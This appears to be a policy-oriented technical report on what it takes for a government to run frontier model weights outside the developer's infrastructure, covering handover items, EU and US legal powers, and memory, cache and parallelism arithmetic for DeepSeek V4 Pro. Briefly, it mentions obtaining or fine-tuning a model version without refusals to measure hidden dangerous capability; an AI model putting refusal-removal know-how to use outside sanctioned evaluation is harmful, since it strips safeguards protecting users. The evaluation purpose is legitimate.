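# The engineering burden of running frontier model weights outside the developer's infrastructure

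## What has to be handed over, and what is needed to run it

A frontier AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is essentially a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. During training, software runs the model on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. When training ends, the weights are stored in ordinary files. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a single drive.

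Copying a model is easy, but running the copy is harder because the weight files contain no program. Generating text from them requires software that does the right arithmetic in the right order, and machines with enough fast memory to hold all the weights at once. Developers build both for themselves, in data centres they own or rent. A government team that receives the weights has to rebuild enough of this software and hardware to do its work. The engineering burden is the people, computing and time this takes.

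Most users never face this burden. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers send requests to the developer's or a partner's servers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. With an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2, anyone may download the weights. MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that users can then modify the model and run it on their own or rented machines. Nearly everything the public knows about running large models outside the developer's infrastructure comes from open-weight models.

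### How the files produce text

Inference is the process of running a trained model. First, the tokenizer, a small program with a fixed vocabulary, cuts the text into tokens (short words or fragments of longer ones) and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The model looks up one row of weights for each token number and passes this list of numbers through dozens of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a second operation transforms the result. The intermediate values are called activations. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next.

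A weight file records only the names, shapes and values of the arrays. The architecture code specifies which array multiplies which, in what order, and with what constants. If an array has the wrong shape, the program stops and the mistake is easy to notice. But a wrong constant, say in the formula that marks each token's position in the text, often raises no error. The model still writes fluent but somewhat worse sentences, and an evaluator with nothing to compare them against may mistake a broken copy for a weak model.

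The tokenizer has to be the original too. Row 5,000 of the lookup table stands for a particular fragment only because the tokenizer gave that fragment the number 5,000 during training. A different tokenizer would number the fragments differently, so the model would look up the wrong rows and produce gibberish.

The chat template is a subtler dependency. The model processes a conversation as one unbroken run of tokens, so the software uses the template to mark where the user's turn starts, where a tool's output starts and where the answer should end. Developers train the model on a specific set of markers. If the software uses different ones, the model may continue past the end of its answer or fail to recognise the result of a tool it has just used. Either error is enough to ruin the score on a test in which the model operates a computer over hundreds of steps.

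Developers often store weights in fewer bits than they used in training, a practice called quantisation. A four-bit code can take only sixteen values, so each small block of weights shares a scale factor that stretches the codes to the right range. A stored 3 represents 0.03 if the scale is 0.01, but 1.5 if the scale is 0.5. Recovering usable weights from the codes therefore requires the scales and the rule for combining the two.

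The last things to hand over are the serving settings, which are not stored in the weights and can each change a test result. They include the rule for picking a token from the probabilities, the longest text the model may read or write, and, for models that reason before they answer, how long the reasoning may run.

### The machines and the software between them

The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips built for neural networks, such as NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Each has its own fast memory, a few hundred gigabytes at most on current designs. A terabyte of weights must therefore be split across several accelerators, which exchange results many times for every token. A node is one server, usually with four or eight accelerators joined by very fast links. The links within and between nodes make up the interconnect. Those between nodes are generally slower, so a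 model that fits in one node is much easier to run than one that doesn't. Engineers can divide the work in several ways, known collectively as parallelism.

Most of the largest open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts. Many of their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. This greatly reduces the arithmetic per token, because only a small fraction of the model's parameters are active. The memory savings are much smaller, because the next token may go to different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded for the model to run fast.

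Inference also has two phases that strain the hardware differently. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel, and the limit is usually how fast the chips can calculate. During decode, it produces one token at a time, and the chips must reread the active weights from memory for each one, so the limit is usually memory speed. To compensate, operators decode for many users at once, so that one reading of the weights can serve all of them. To avoid recomputing earlier text at each step, the software stores intermediate results from the attention operation in the KV cache (for "keys and values"). The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests, and in long runs it can compete with the weights for memory.

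Running the weights takes two layers of software, kernels and a serving engine. Kernels are small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on one type of chip. A kernel tuned for an NVIDIA GPU will not run on a TPU as is. The serving engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang, runs above the kernels. It loads the weights, divides them among the accelerators, queues requests and manages the cache. It can run only architectures that someone has added support for. For a prominent open-weight model, volunteers and the developer often do that work around the day of release. For a closed model with an unpublished design, nobody outside the developer has done it, so the recipient must either write the code or take over the developer's own engine and the internal systems it depends on.

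### The contents of a handover

A complete handover thus includes a good deal more than weights. The list below follows from how the models work.

| Item | What it supplies | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files, index and checksums | The learned numbers, and proof that the copy is intact | Loading fails, or damaged values go unnoticed |
| Architecture code and configuration | The order of operations, the sizes and the constants | The model does not load, or runs with degraded output |
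| Tokenizer and special tokens | The translation between text and token numbers | Gibberish, or answers that never end |
| Chat template and tool-call format | The layout of conversations and tool results | Failures in multi-step tasks |
| Number formats and scale factors | The meaning of the stored codes | Wrong values throughout |
| Kernels, or exact library versions | Fast operations on a named chip | Very slow inference, or none |
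| Serving engine and its settings | Division across accelerators, cache precision, token selection | Memory failures, or altered behaviour |
| System prompts, safety classifiers and other companion models | The rest of the product that users meet | Tests cover the bare model only |
| Reference outputs and scores | The developer's own results on fixed prompts | No way to tell a faithful copy from a poor one |
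| Other versions of the model, such as one without refusals | A view of abilities that safety training hides | Underestimates of dangerous capability |
| Training code and settings | A tested starting point for retraining | Weeks of trial and error |
| Documentation and a named engineer | Answers to what the files leave out | Guesswork |

Open-weight releases usually cover the first five rows and recommend settings for a serving engine. They less often include reference outputs detailed enough to check a copy token by token. A team negotiating the handover of a closed model should probably ask for these outputs before anything else in the lower half of the list, since they take the developer almost no effort to produce and would expose most of the silent errors described above.

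### What governments may ask for

The main reason for a government to hold weights is independence from the developer. An evaluator using the developer's API relies on the developer for speed, the model version and everything between the request and the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting problems. Safeguards on a commercial product can hide what the model can do, and rate limits may leave too few runs for a statistically significant result. Other teams can replicate a finding only if the same version stays available. Evaluators may also have little time with a model. The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

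Charnock and colleagues also caution that deeper access increases the risk of theft and takes up staff time at the developer. They add that a developer can provide a fair part of this access without handing over the parameters, by building an API that gives outsiders some of the tools for studying a model's internals.

The engineering burden that a legal instrument places on a government depends on whether it provides for a copy of the weights or for access to a model that somebody else keeps running. A developer can grant access on its own servers, where everything already works. If the developer transfers the weights instead, the government takes on the engineering needed to run them.

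Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request information and documents. Providers that do not respond, or that give incomplete or misleading information, face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The documents may describe a model's architecture, but Article 91 does not give the Commission access to a running model. Article 92, which covers evaluations, lets the Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but its text does not contain the word "weights" (European Commission, *Article 92*, as consolidated in July 2026).

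*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since the summer, provides that access for an evaluation "may include" source code, "access to model weights", the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The request must suit the objectives of the evaluation, and the provider may not impose constraints that "materially impede" it.

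EU law now extends to weights. It does not expressly grant a right to take a copy away, but several of its provisions make a copy less necessary. The Commission may set minimum levels of performance, latency (the delay before a response) and throughput (the volume of work per second), and it may require the provider to switch off logging that would record its tests. Two of the better practical reasons for wanting one's own copy are that the developer's service may be slow and that the developer can see the test questions. If the Commission uses these powers in full, it could get much of the benefit of holding the weights while the provider's engineers keep the machines running.

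The clearest transfer provision is in an American bill that is not law. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025, and the U.S. Senate text was still only a proposal in February 2026. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to "provide to the Secretary, on request, materials and information necessary" for a testing programme at the Department of Energy, on pain of a fine of at least $1 million a day. The materials may include:

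- "the underlying code"
- the training data
- "model weights or other adjustable parameters"
- "the interface engine or other implementation"
- "detailed information regarding the training, model architecture, or other aspects"

This is the closest any of these instruments comes to a handover list. "Interface engine" is not a standard term and may be a mistake for "inference engine", which would mean the serving software. The text does not name tokenizers, templates or reference outputs, but its catch-all phrases seem wide enough to cover them. The training data, however, is of no use for running the model.

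The instrument in force in the United States is weaker. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could "provide the Federal Government with access to covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before giving them to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency defines which models are covered, based on their cyber capability. The order does not mention weights, and it rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. MacCarthy calls the resulting review "voluntary in name only", because any company that refuses faces the threat of export controls, and adds that it apparently excludes open-weight models. A government needs no legal power to obtain those, since it can download them.

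The 30-day window matters a great deal if weights ever change hands under such a framework. It closes when the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, possibly well before public release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) records that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days. A team that spent ten of them getting the model to run would have about half the window left for experiments, and under a 14-day limit it would have no time left.

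The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) would instead embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), though most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, released an outline in November 2026 and, as Targeted News Service reported, the text of a discussion draft on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency. Neither account mentions weights. Evaluators inside a company would presumably work on its machines, in which case the burden would be closer to learning an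 unfamiliar system than to building one.

### Four tasks with different burdens

How much a team must build depends heavily on what it wants to do with the model. Charnock and colleagues sort access into black-box (send queries, read outputs), grey-box (see some internals, such as activations or token probabilities) and white-box (full access, including the ability to retrain). A team that holds the weights is limited by effort rather than permission, so it helps to divide the work by task.

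Getting one answer from the model is the smallest task. The team needs correct code and enough memory, but speed hardly matters, so it can use plain, slow operations instead of tuned kernels and keep part of the weights in ordinary server memory, fetching them as needed. A successful answer shows little more than that the files load and nothing is grossly wrong.

A full evaluation may involve thousands of problems, several attempts at each, and long runs in which the model writes code, executes it and reads the results. Throughput determines whether this takes days or months, so the team needs tuned kernels, a serving engine and enough memory for a large KV cache. It also needs an evaluation harness, which is software that presents the tasks, isolates the model's tools from the outside world, scores the results and keeps logs. The copy must behave like the original for the scores to apply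 to the original.

Researchers read a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, to look for signs of computation that its output does not reveal, such as knowledge it withholds. Serving engines make activations hard to collect because they save time by merging operations and discarding intermediate values as soon as possible. When the model is split over many accelerators, each chip may also hold only part of the set. The team therefore has to modify the engine or use slower research software. Researchers also have to choose in advance which activations to keep because of their volume. In a model with 60 layers and 7,000 values per token at each layer, one token produces 420,000 values, or 840 kilobytes at two bytes each, and a million tokens produce 840 gigabytes.

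Retraining, usually in the lighter form called fine-tuning, changes the weights. An evaluator might do it to remove refusals and see what the model can do without them. The machines must hold the weights, a gradient for each one (the direction in which to adjust it), and usually two running averages that steady the adjustments. With common methods this takes around 16 bytes per parameter before any activations, against one or two for inference, so retraining can require roughly ten times the hardware. Lighter methods freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, which removes most of the extra memory. But they still have to send gradients back through the whole model, and many inference kernels have no backward version. Weights that the developer released only in a four-bit format may need to be converted before training.

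These burdens do not rank neatly from lightest to heaviest. A research group that reads activations on a few hundred prompts may need less hardware but more specialised people than one that runs a large agent evaluation.

### What the evidence can support

Anyone who knows a model's size and number format can calculate the minimum memory it needs. The other evidence on the burden consists of published deployments, engineers' reports of moving models between types of chip, controlled comparisons of one model on different servers, benchmarks of software tools, the experience of governments, and staffing and budget records. The deployments show what operators used in practice, but many were designed for thousands of simultaneous users, which is more than an evaluation team needs. The main question is how many people the work takes and for how long. Staffing records come closest to answering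 it, but they rarely separate the work of running models from an institute's other work.

The main limit on the evidence is that much less is public about closed models than about open-weight ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the configuration files and often a technical report, and outsiders post their settings, speeds and failures. Developers of closed models generally disclose neither parameter counts nor architectures, and say little about how they serve the models. Estimates for a closed model therefore rely on open-weight models of similar presumed size. These estimates could understate the work, because public serving engines already support open-weight models, which makes them easier to run than a closed model built around one company's internal software. They could also overstate it, because a closed model handed over in good faith might come with help that no download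 includes, from the engineers who built the system and know why it fails.

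## Calculating how many accelerators a model needs

A model's parameter count and number format determine how much memory its weights take. The serving software and the text being processed need additional memory. The speed at which the chips can read that memory limits how fast the model writes. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a useful example because its developer has published almost every number the calculation needs. DeepSeek's model card lists 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token. The weights use four bits per parameter for the experts and eight bits for most of the rest, according to the summary of the Hugging Face model card in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

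### Memory for the weights

The basic formula is a single multiplication:

*memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

Each parameter takes two bytes in a 16-bit format, one byte in an eight-bit format and half a byte in a four-bit format. V4 Pro's weights would therefore need 3,200 GB, 1,600 GB or 800 GB, respectively.

Four-bit weights take slightly more than half a byte each because their scale factors must also be stored. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a format in which 32 weights share one scale. The weights take 16 bytes and the scale takes one, for a total of 17 bytes, or about 0.53 bytes per weight.

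This is enough to predict the size of the download. Each layer has 384 experts that the router can choose from, and each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or 66 million parameters. That makes 25.4 billion parameters per layer, which take up 13.5 GB. The model has 61 layers plus an extra block that predicts further ahead. If that block has the same number and size of experts, the experts take up about 836 GB. The remaining parameters, roughly 25 billion at about one byte each, bring the total to roughly 861 GB. The deployment recipe in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* gives the download size as about 865 GB. DeepSeek distributes it mostly in files of 13.9 GB, about the size of one layer with its attention weights.

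Published sizes don't always agree this well. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* recipe puts the files at about 960 GB. The August release is also larger than the April preview, apparently because it includes an extra module for drafting several tokens at once. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists the August release at 832 GiB (893 GB). A team should add up the actual file sizes before booking machines.

A node with eight H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB of accelerator memory, and one with eight of the newer B200s has 1,536 GB, according to Spheron, a company that rents them. Some of this memory must hold the current batch's activations, buffers for messages between chips and scratch space for kernels, so not all of it is available for weights and cache. The table assumes that this working space takes 10% of the memory, which is sometimes too low. For example, the vLLM recipe for AMD's MI355X limits the engine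 to 60% of the memory.

| Bytes per parameter | Weights | H200 nodes | Left for cache | B200 nodes | Left for cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,200 GB | 4 | 860 GB | 3 | 950 GB |
| 1 | 1,600 GB | 2 | 430 GB | 2 | 1,160 GB |
| 0.5 | 800 GB | 1 | 215 GB | 1 | 580 GB |
| 0.54 (as released in April) | 865 GB | 1 | 150 GB | 1 | 520 GB |

Without the allowance for working space, three H200 nodes would hold the two-byte version, but less than 8 GB per chip would be left for everything else.

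Expanding V4 Pro's four-bit weights to eight bits does not improve accuracy. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the conversion is lossless, so the larger copy contains the same values. But a team whose chips or kernels cannot handle the four-bit format may have to expand the weights anyway, and would then need two nodes instead of one. Storing a model in fewer bits than its developer used saves hardware but may degrade the model's behaviour.

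### Memory for the KV cache

Attention compares the current token with stored "keys" for earlier tokens to decide which of them are relevant, then mixes in the matching "values". Models do this several times in parallel, in units called heads. In a conventional design, the cache takes:

*2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens × simultaneous requests*

The 2 stands for one key and one value. *DeepSeek-V4* uses a common arrangement as its baseline, with eight KV heads of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number. With V4 Pro's 61 layers, that comes to 250 KB per token, or 262 GB for a text of a million tokens (1,048,576). One such text would take up almost a quarter of an H200 node's memory.

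Designers have found ways to reduce each factor. Together AI, which hosts models for customers, lists methods that reduce the number of heads, compress keys and values into a smaller shared representation, or use fewer bytes per number. The engineer yiliu30 calculates that the cache for a million tokens shrinks to 61 GiB (66 GB) if each layer stores one vector of 512 numbers per token instead of the eight keys and eight values.

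V4 Pro also reduces the number of tokens it has to store. Thirty of its layers merge every four tokens into one cache entry, and the other 31 merge every 128. In the four-token layers, a small indexer scores the entries and picks the 1,024 most relevant to read. Every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed to preserve the details of the most recent text.

For a million tokens at two bytes per number, a four-token layer holds 262,144 entries, each with 512 numbers for attention and 128 for the indexer, which takes 336 MB. A 128-token layer holds 8,192 entries of 512 numbers, or 8 MB. All the layers together take 10.3 GB, which matches the 9.62 GiB that vLLM calculates. vLLM then stores the entries in eight and four bits, which roughly halves the total to a little over 5 GB. That is about 5 KB per token, or 2% of the baseline.

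This matters most in agent evaluations, because a run can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens with code, commands and results. DeepSeek allowed up to 512,000 tokens of context and 500 steps in its tests of coding agents. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set budgets of 500,000 to a million weighted tokens per task when it evaluated the model. A transcript of 500,000 tokens needs about 2.5 GB of cache. If the chips share the cache evenly, one H200 node can hold about 60 such transcripts at once, and one B200 node about 210. Under the conventional baseline, each transcript would need 125 GB, so the H200 node would hold one and the B200 node four.

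Operators can fit a larger cache by moving part of it to ordinary server memory. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, did this for V4's four-token layers and raised throughput on long texts by up to three times. The formula also changes between releases. DeepSeek V4.1 shares compressed entries between layers (LMSYS, *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1*, 2026), so a calculation for V4 would not apply to it.

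### Speed during prefill and decode

Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so reading a prompt costs:

*operations for prefill ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens*

For V4 Pro this is 98 billion operations per token, or about 10 quadrillion for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. An H200 can do about 2 quadrillion eight-bit operations per second at best, so a full node would need at least 0.6 seconds. Four-bit weights do not lower this figure because, as *DeepSeek-V4* notes, current hardware has the same peak speed for mixed four- and eight-bit operations as for eight-bit ones.

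The rule's result is best treated as a lower bound because it leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside attention, whose number grows faster than the length of the text. At a million tokens, the rule gives about six seconds for V4 Pro, and attention may double that. According to NVIDIA's recipe for the August release, the first token takes minutes at this length.

In decode, the limit is how fast the chips can read the active weights:

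*time per step ≥ bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth*

NVIDIA rates the H200's memory bandwidth at 4.8 terabytes per second and the B200's at about 8, so a node of eight has 38 terabytes per second with H200s and 64 with B200s. For each token, V4 Pro reads about 25 GB of weights that every token uses and about 13 GB for six of the 384 experts in each layer. An H200 node reads this 38 GB in one millisecond, so its ideal speed is about 1,000 tokens per second. The ideal speed of a B200 node is about 1,700.

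Most of this speed comes from the mixture-of-experts design. A conventional model of the same size would use all 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so it would need 33 times as much arithmetic, and the same H200 node could generate at most 44 tokens per second. Both models would need the same amount of memory, because a mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its experts loaded.

Batching helps because the chips can read a weight once and apply it to many requests. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2025) calculates how large a batch must be to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. Multiplying a batch of *b* tokens by a matrix of *h* by *n* weights takes 2*bhn* operations, while reading the matrix takes 2*hn* bytes at two bytes per weight. The arithmetic takes at least as long as the reading only if *b* is at least the chip's operations per second divided by the bytes it can read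 per second. For NVIDIA's older A100 chip, that is 312 trillion divided by 2 trillion, or 156 tokens.

A mixture of experts needs far larger batches, since each expert receives only some of the tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' example, each token goes to two of eight experts, so a batch of 156 gives each expert 39 tokens on average, and the chip can use at most a quarter of its arithmetic capacity. V4 Pro sends each token to one in every 64 of its experts. By the same reasoning, H200s with four-bit experts need about 110 tokens per expert to use their full arithmetic capacity, which requires about 7,000 simultaneous requests. A public chatbot may have that many, but a government evaluation almost certainly doesn't. Its chips will spend most of their time reading memory, so memory bandwidth will matter more than the headline arithmetic speed.

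A small batch also benefits less from shared reading, because each new request tends to need experts that no other request is using. If the router spreads tokens evenly and at random, a batch of *B* requests uses a fraction 1 − (1 − 6/384)^*B* of the experts in each layer. The table uses this fraction to estimate ideal decode speeds on one node, excluding the time to read the cache.

| Requests at once | Experts touched per layer | Read per step | H200 node, tokens per second: each (total) | B200 node, tokens per second: each (total) |
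|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 38 GB | 1,000 (1,000) | 1,700 (1,700) |
| 8 | 45 | 122 GB | 310 (2,500) | 520 (4,200) |
| 64 | 244 | 547 GB | 70 (4,500) | 117 (7,500) |
| 256 | 377 | 832 GB | 46 (11,800) | 77 (19,700) |

Serving 64 requests at once instead of one increases total output only 4.5 times. Going from 64 to 256 increases it another 2.6 times and slows each request by only a third, because the chips are already reading most of the experts at 64. Cache reading adds little for V4 Pro because the model reads only the entries its indexer selects and the indexer's own small keys. For a transcript of 500,000 tokens, this comes to around a third of a gigabyte per step.

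At 4,500 tokens per second, an evaluation that produces 100 million tokens would take six hours. At a tenth of that speed it would take two and a half days, which is tolerable for most purposes. Measured speeds fall well short of the ideal, but a single node can lose some speed and still finish in an acceptable time.

### Dividing the model among chips

V4 Pro does not fit on one chip, so even a single-node deployment has to split it across several. Methods of splitting a model differ mainly in how much data the chips must send each other and how often. Inside an H200 node, each chip can send about 450 GB per second to the others over NVIDIA's NVLink. A typical network link between nodes carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second per chip, which is about nine times slower.

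**Tensor parallelism** cuts the weight matrices into slices and gives every chip a slice of every layer. The chips all work on the same tokens and must add their partial results together before the next operation can start. This usually happens twice per layer, so V4 Pro needs 122 exchanges for every step. Each exchange involves 7,168 numbers per token, or about 14 KB at two bytes per number.

During decode, the amount of data is trivial, but the delays add up. If one exchange takes 10 microseconds, 122 of them take 1.2 milliseconds, which is longer than the ideal step for a single request. During prefill, the volume of data is the problem. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, each chip must send at least 175 GB of partial results, which takes 0.4 seconds over NVLink and 3.5 seconds over the network, compared with 0.6 seconds for the arithmetic. Operators therefore usually keep tensor parallelism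 within one node, as Zhu and colleagues note.

Tensor parallelism can also waste cache memory. Chips normally divide the cache by head, but V4 Pro has only one KV head, so each chip may store a complete copy. After the weights and a 10% allowance, an H200 node should have room for about 25 million tokens, but NVIDIA's recipe for the August release reports room for roughly 3.1 million. That is one-eighth as many, and the node has eight chips, so duplication is the likely explanation. The node would then hold six transcripts of 500,000 tokens, about a tenth of the estimate for an evenly shared cache.

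Serving engines can address this with decode context parallelism, which divides the cache by position in the text, so that with eight chips, each stores every eighth entry. As SGLang's *Decode Context Parallelism* explains, each chip runs attention over its own share and returns a partial answer and the total attention weight for that share. The chips can then combine the partial answers exactly. vLLM offers the same method and needs no extra chips for it. A team would still have to check that its engine supports the method for its model.

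**Pipeline parallelism** gives each chip or node a block of consecutive layers. Each node runs its layers and passes the activations to the next. The nodes communicate only at the boundaries between blocks, so the method suits slow links. V4 Pro carries four parallel streams of activations between layers, or about 57 KB per token at two bytes per number. For the same prompt of 100,000 tokens, the first node sends 5.7 GB to the next, which takes about 0.1 seconds over one network link.

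A pipeline doesn't make a single request any faster. While the second node works on a token, the first is idle unless it has another request to process. Pipelines therefore increase total output when there are many requests, but add a small delay to each one.

**Expert parallelism** places different experts on different chips. At each layer, the chips send every token to the chips that hold its chosen experts, then send the results back. This keeps each expert whole, which helps because chips handle whole matrices more efficiently than thin slices. For V4 Pro, a token and one of its experts exchange about 21.5 KB, so with six experts in each of 61 layers, the traffic is up to 7.9 MB per token.

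*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that if chips calculate and communicate at the same time, each gigabyte per second of link bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H200 working at full speed would therefore need around 330 GB per second. NVLink provides that, but a network link of 50 GB per second provides less than a sixth of it. The shortfall is smaller in practice because chips rarely reach full speed, especially during decode with few requests.

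**Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and different requests to process. The copies don't exchange data. For an evaluation made up of many separate tasks, this is the easiest way to use a second node if the model fits on one.

Operators often mix these methods within one model. vLLM's sample command for V4 Pro on eight B200s applies expert parallelism to the experts and data parallelism to everything else. Each chip handles its own requests and keeps its own cache, so no cache is duplicated, but each chip also needs a full copy of the attention weights and other shared parts. These take about 25 GB per chip, or 175 GB more per node than a single copy would. A B200 node has enough memory for the extra copies and would still have room for about 140 transcripts. On an H200 node, the extra copies would need more than the 150 GB left for the cache. The best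 way to divide a model can therefore differ between two generations of chip from the same company.

Running a model across several nodes also takes more setup. *Distributed vLLM Inference*, a tutorial for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, starts a model on one node with one main command. For two nodes, users must create a cluster with another program, Ray, connect the machines through it and configure the network before starting vLLM. This is perhaps a day's work for someone who knows the system, but it adds several possible points of failure.

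The node boundary matters less on newer equipment. NVIDIA's GB200 systems come in trays of four GPUs, too few for V4 Pro, so vLLM's recipe uses two trays. NVLink can connect the trays, so the chips communicate much as they would inside one server. When a team compares machines, the number of chips that share a fast link is as important as the memory on each chip.

### A closed model of 5 trillion parameters

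The figure of 5 trillion is only an illustration. With the same 10% allowance, the weights would need:

| Bytes per parameter | Weights | H200 nodes | Left for cache | B200 nodes | Left for cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 GB | 10 | 150 GB | 8 | 1,060 GB |
| 1 | 5,000 GB | 5 | 75 GB | 4 | 530 GB |
| 0.5 | 2,500 GB | 3 | 545 GB | 2 | 265 GB |

The table shows minimums, and a team would probably need more nodes. Five H200 nodes at one byte per parameter leave less than 2 GB per chip for cache, so a sixth node would be necessary in practice. Models also do not split evenly across every number of chips. For example, a layer with 128 attention heads splits evenly over 16 or 32 chips but not over 24 or 40.

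No version fits on one node, so the team has to deal with the network from the start. Speed depends on the number of active parameters. If the model uses 3% of its parameters for each token, as V4 Pro does, about 150 billion are active. At one byte each on four B200 nodes, the ideal speed for a single request would be 1,700 tokens per second if all 32 chips could read their share simultaneously. A more realistic setup is a pipeline across the four nodes, where only one node works on the request at a time and the limit drops to about 430 tokens per second.

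The cache is the largest unknown. If the model has 100 layers and the conventional arrangement of eight KV heads, a transcript of 500,000 tokens would take 205 GB, and four B200 nodes could hold only two at a time. With compression like V4's, the same transcript would take about 4 GB, and the nodes could hold around 130. The design of the attention layers affects the size of an agent evaluation more than the choice between H200 and B200 does. A government planning to receive a closed model should therefore ask how many bytes of cache each token needs, as well as how many parameters the model has. A developer could probably give the cache figure without revealing much else about the design.

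### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas assume that the chips share the work evenly, but with expert parallelism some chips get more work than others, and every chip has to wait for the slowest. For 64 requests on eight chips, random routing would give the busiest chip about 15% more experts to read than the average. Real text is routed less evenly than that, and a test set on a single subject, such as hacking tasks, may send a disproportionate share of its tokens to the same experts.

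Software causes larger errors than this. NVIDIA's recipe for the April preview limits an H200 node to texts of 86,016 tokens because of insufficient memory. By the arithmetic above, a million tokens should have fit easily, even with a copy of the cache on every chip. The recipe for the August release does serve a million tokens on the same type of node, although the weights are 28 GB larger. The most likely explanation is a change in the serving software and its settings. A team that relied on the calculation in April would have had the right number of machines but could not have run its longest evaluations.

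Some delays have little to do with the hardware's specifications. NVIDIA says the August release takes 15 to 20 minutes to load on H200s, but advises users to allow several hours on the newer and faster GB200s. If an engine crashes a few times a day during set-up, the longer load time alone limits the team to testing one fix a day instead of a dozen.

The arithmetic also leaves out the work of making the compressed cache usable. vLLM's engineers had to fit five kinds of stored data, with different sizes and update rules, into one memory system, and write new kernels that combine several small operations. They had DeepSeek's weights to test against, as well as its published technical report and reference implementation. Until someone does this engineering work, the model may need as much cache memory as a far less efficient design, or may not run at all.

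## What published deployments of open-weight models required

Published deployments show that running a model takes much more than enough memory to hold it. Some operators only wanted to get a model running or to serve a few users, while others wanted as many tokens per dollar as possible. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* lists 16 GPUs as the smallest unit for the eight-bit version of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. The model's best-known public deployment used 128. A team that bases its budget on the large deployments will pay for too many machines, while a setup modeled on the smallest may be able to handle only two agent runs at a time.

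### A small model on a public supercomputer

The Isambard tutorial shows the whole procedure in an easy case. It uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights take about 70 GB, on nodes with four GPUs each. The steps are:

1. Create a separate Python environment and install fixed versions of vLLM and Ray. This happens on a GPU node, so that the installer picks the GPU versions.
2. Write a script for Slurm, the scheduler that shares the supercomputer among its users. The script requests a node for four hours and tells vLLM where to find the weights and a short configuration file.
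3. Submit the script, wait for Slurm to assign a node, and watch the log until vLLM reports that it has started.
4. To use two nodes, start Ray on one, connect the other to it, check that both appear in the cluster, and then start vLLM inside it.
5. Run a benchmark from another node.

The supercomputer's staff had already downloaded the weights and written the configuration, but the scripts still contain a workaround for a known vLLM problem, and the tutorial tells users to cancel and retry if the two-node start-up hangs at a certain message. The benchmark sent 2,560 prompts of 1,024 tokens, up to 512 at a time, and requested a 1,024-token reply to each.

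| | One node, four GPUs | Two nodes, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, input and output | 35,818 | 20,989 |
| Output tokens per second | 17,909 | 10,494 |
| Input and output tokens per second per GPU | 8,954 | 2,624 |
| Average time per output token | 27 ms | 47 ms |

Doubling the hardware from four GPUs to eight reduced throughput by 41%. Isambard attributes this to delays from tensor parallelism and communication between nodes, or to batches too small to keep eight GPUs busy. A rough calculation points to communication. With 512 requests at once, the model uses nearly all its experts, so each step reads most of the 70 GB of weights. At about 4 terabytes per second per GPU, this takes around 4 milliseconds on four GPUs and 2 on eight. The second node therefore saves at most about 2 milliseconds per step, but the measured time per step rose by 19. The model has 36 layers, so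 tensor parallelism needs about 72 exchanges per step. An extra 0.3 milliseconds for each would explain the whole difference.

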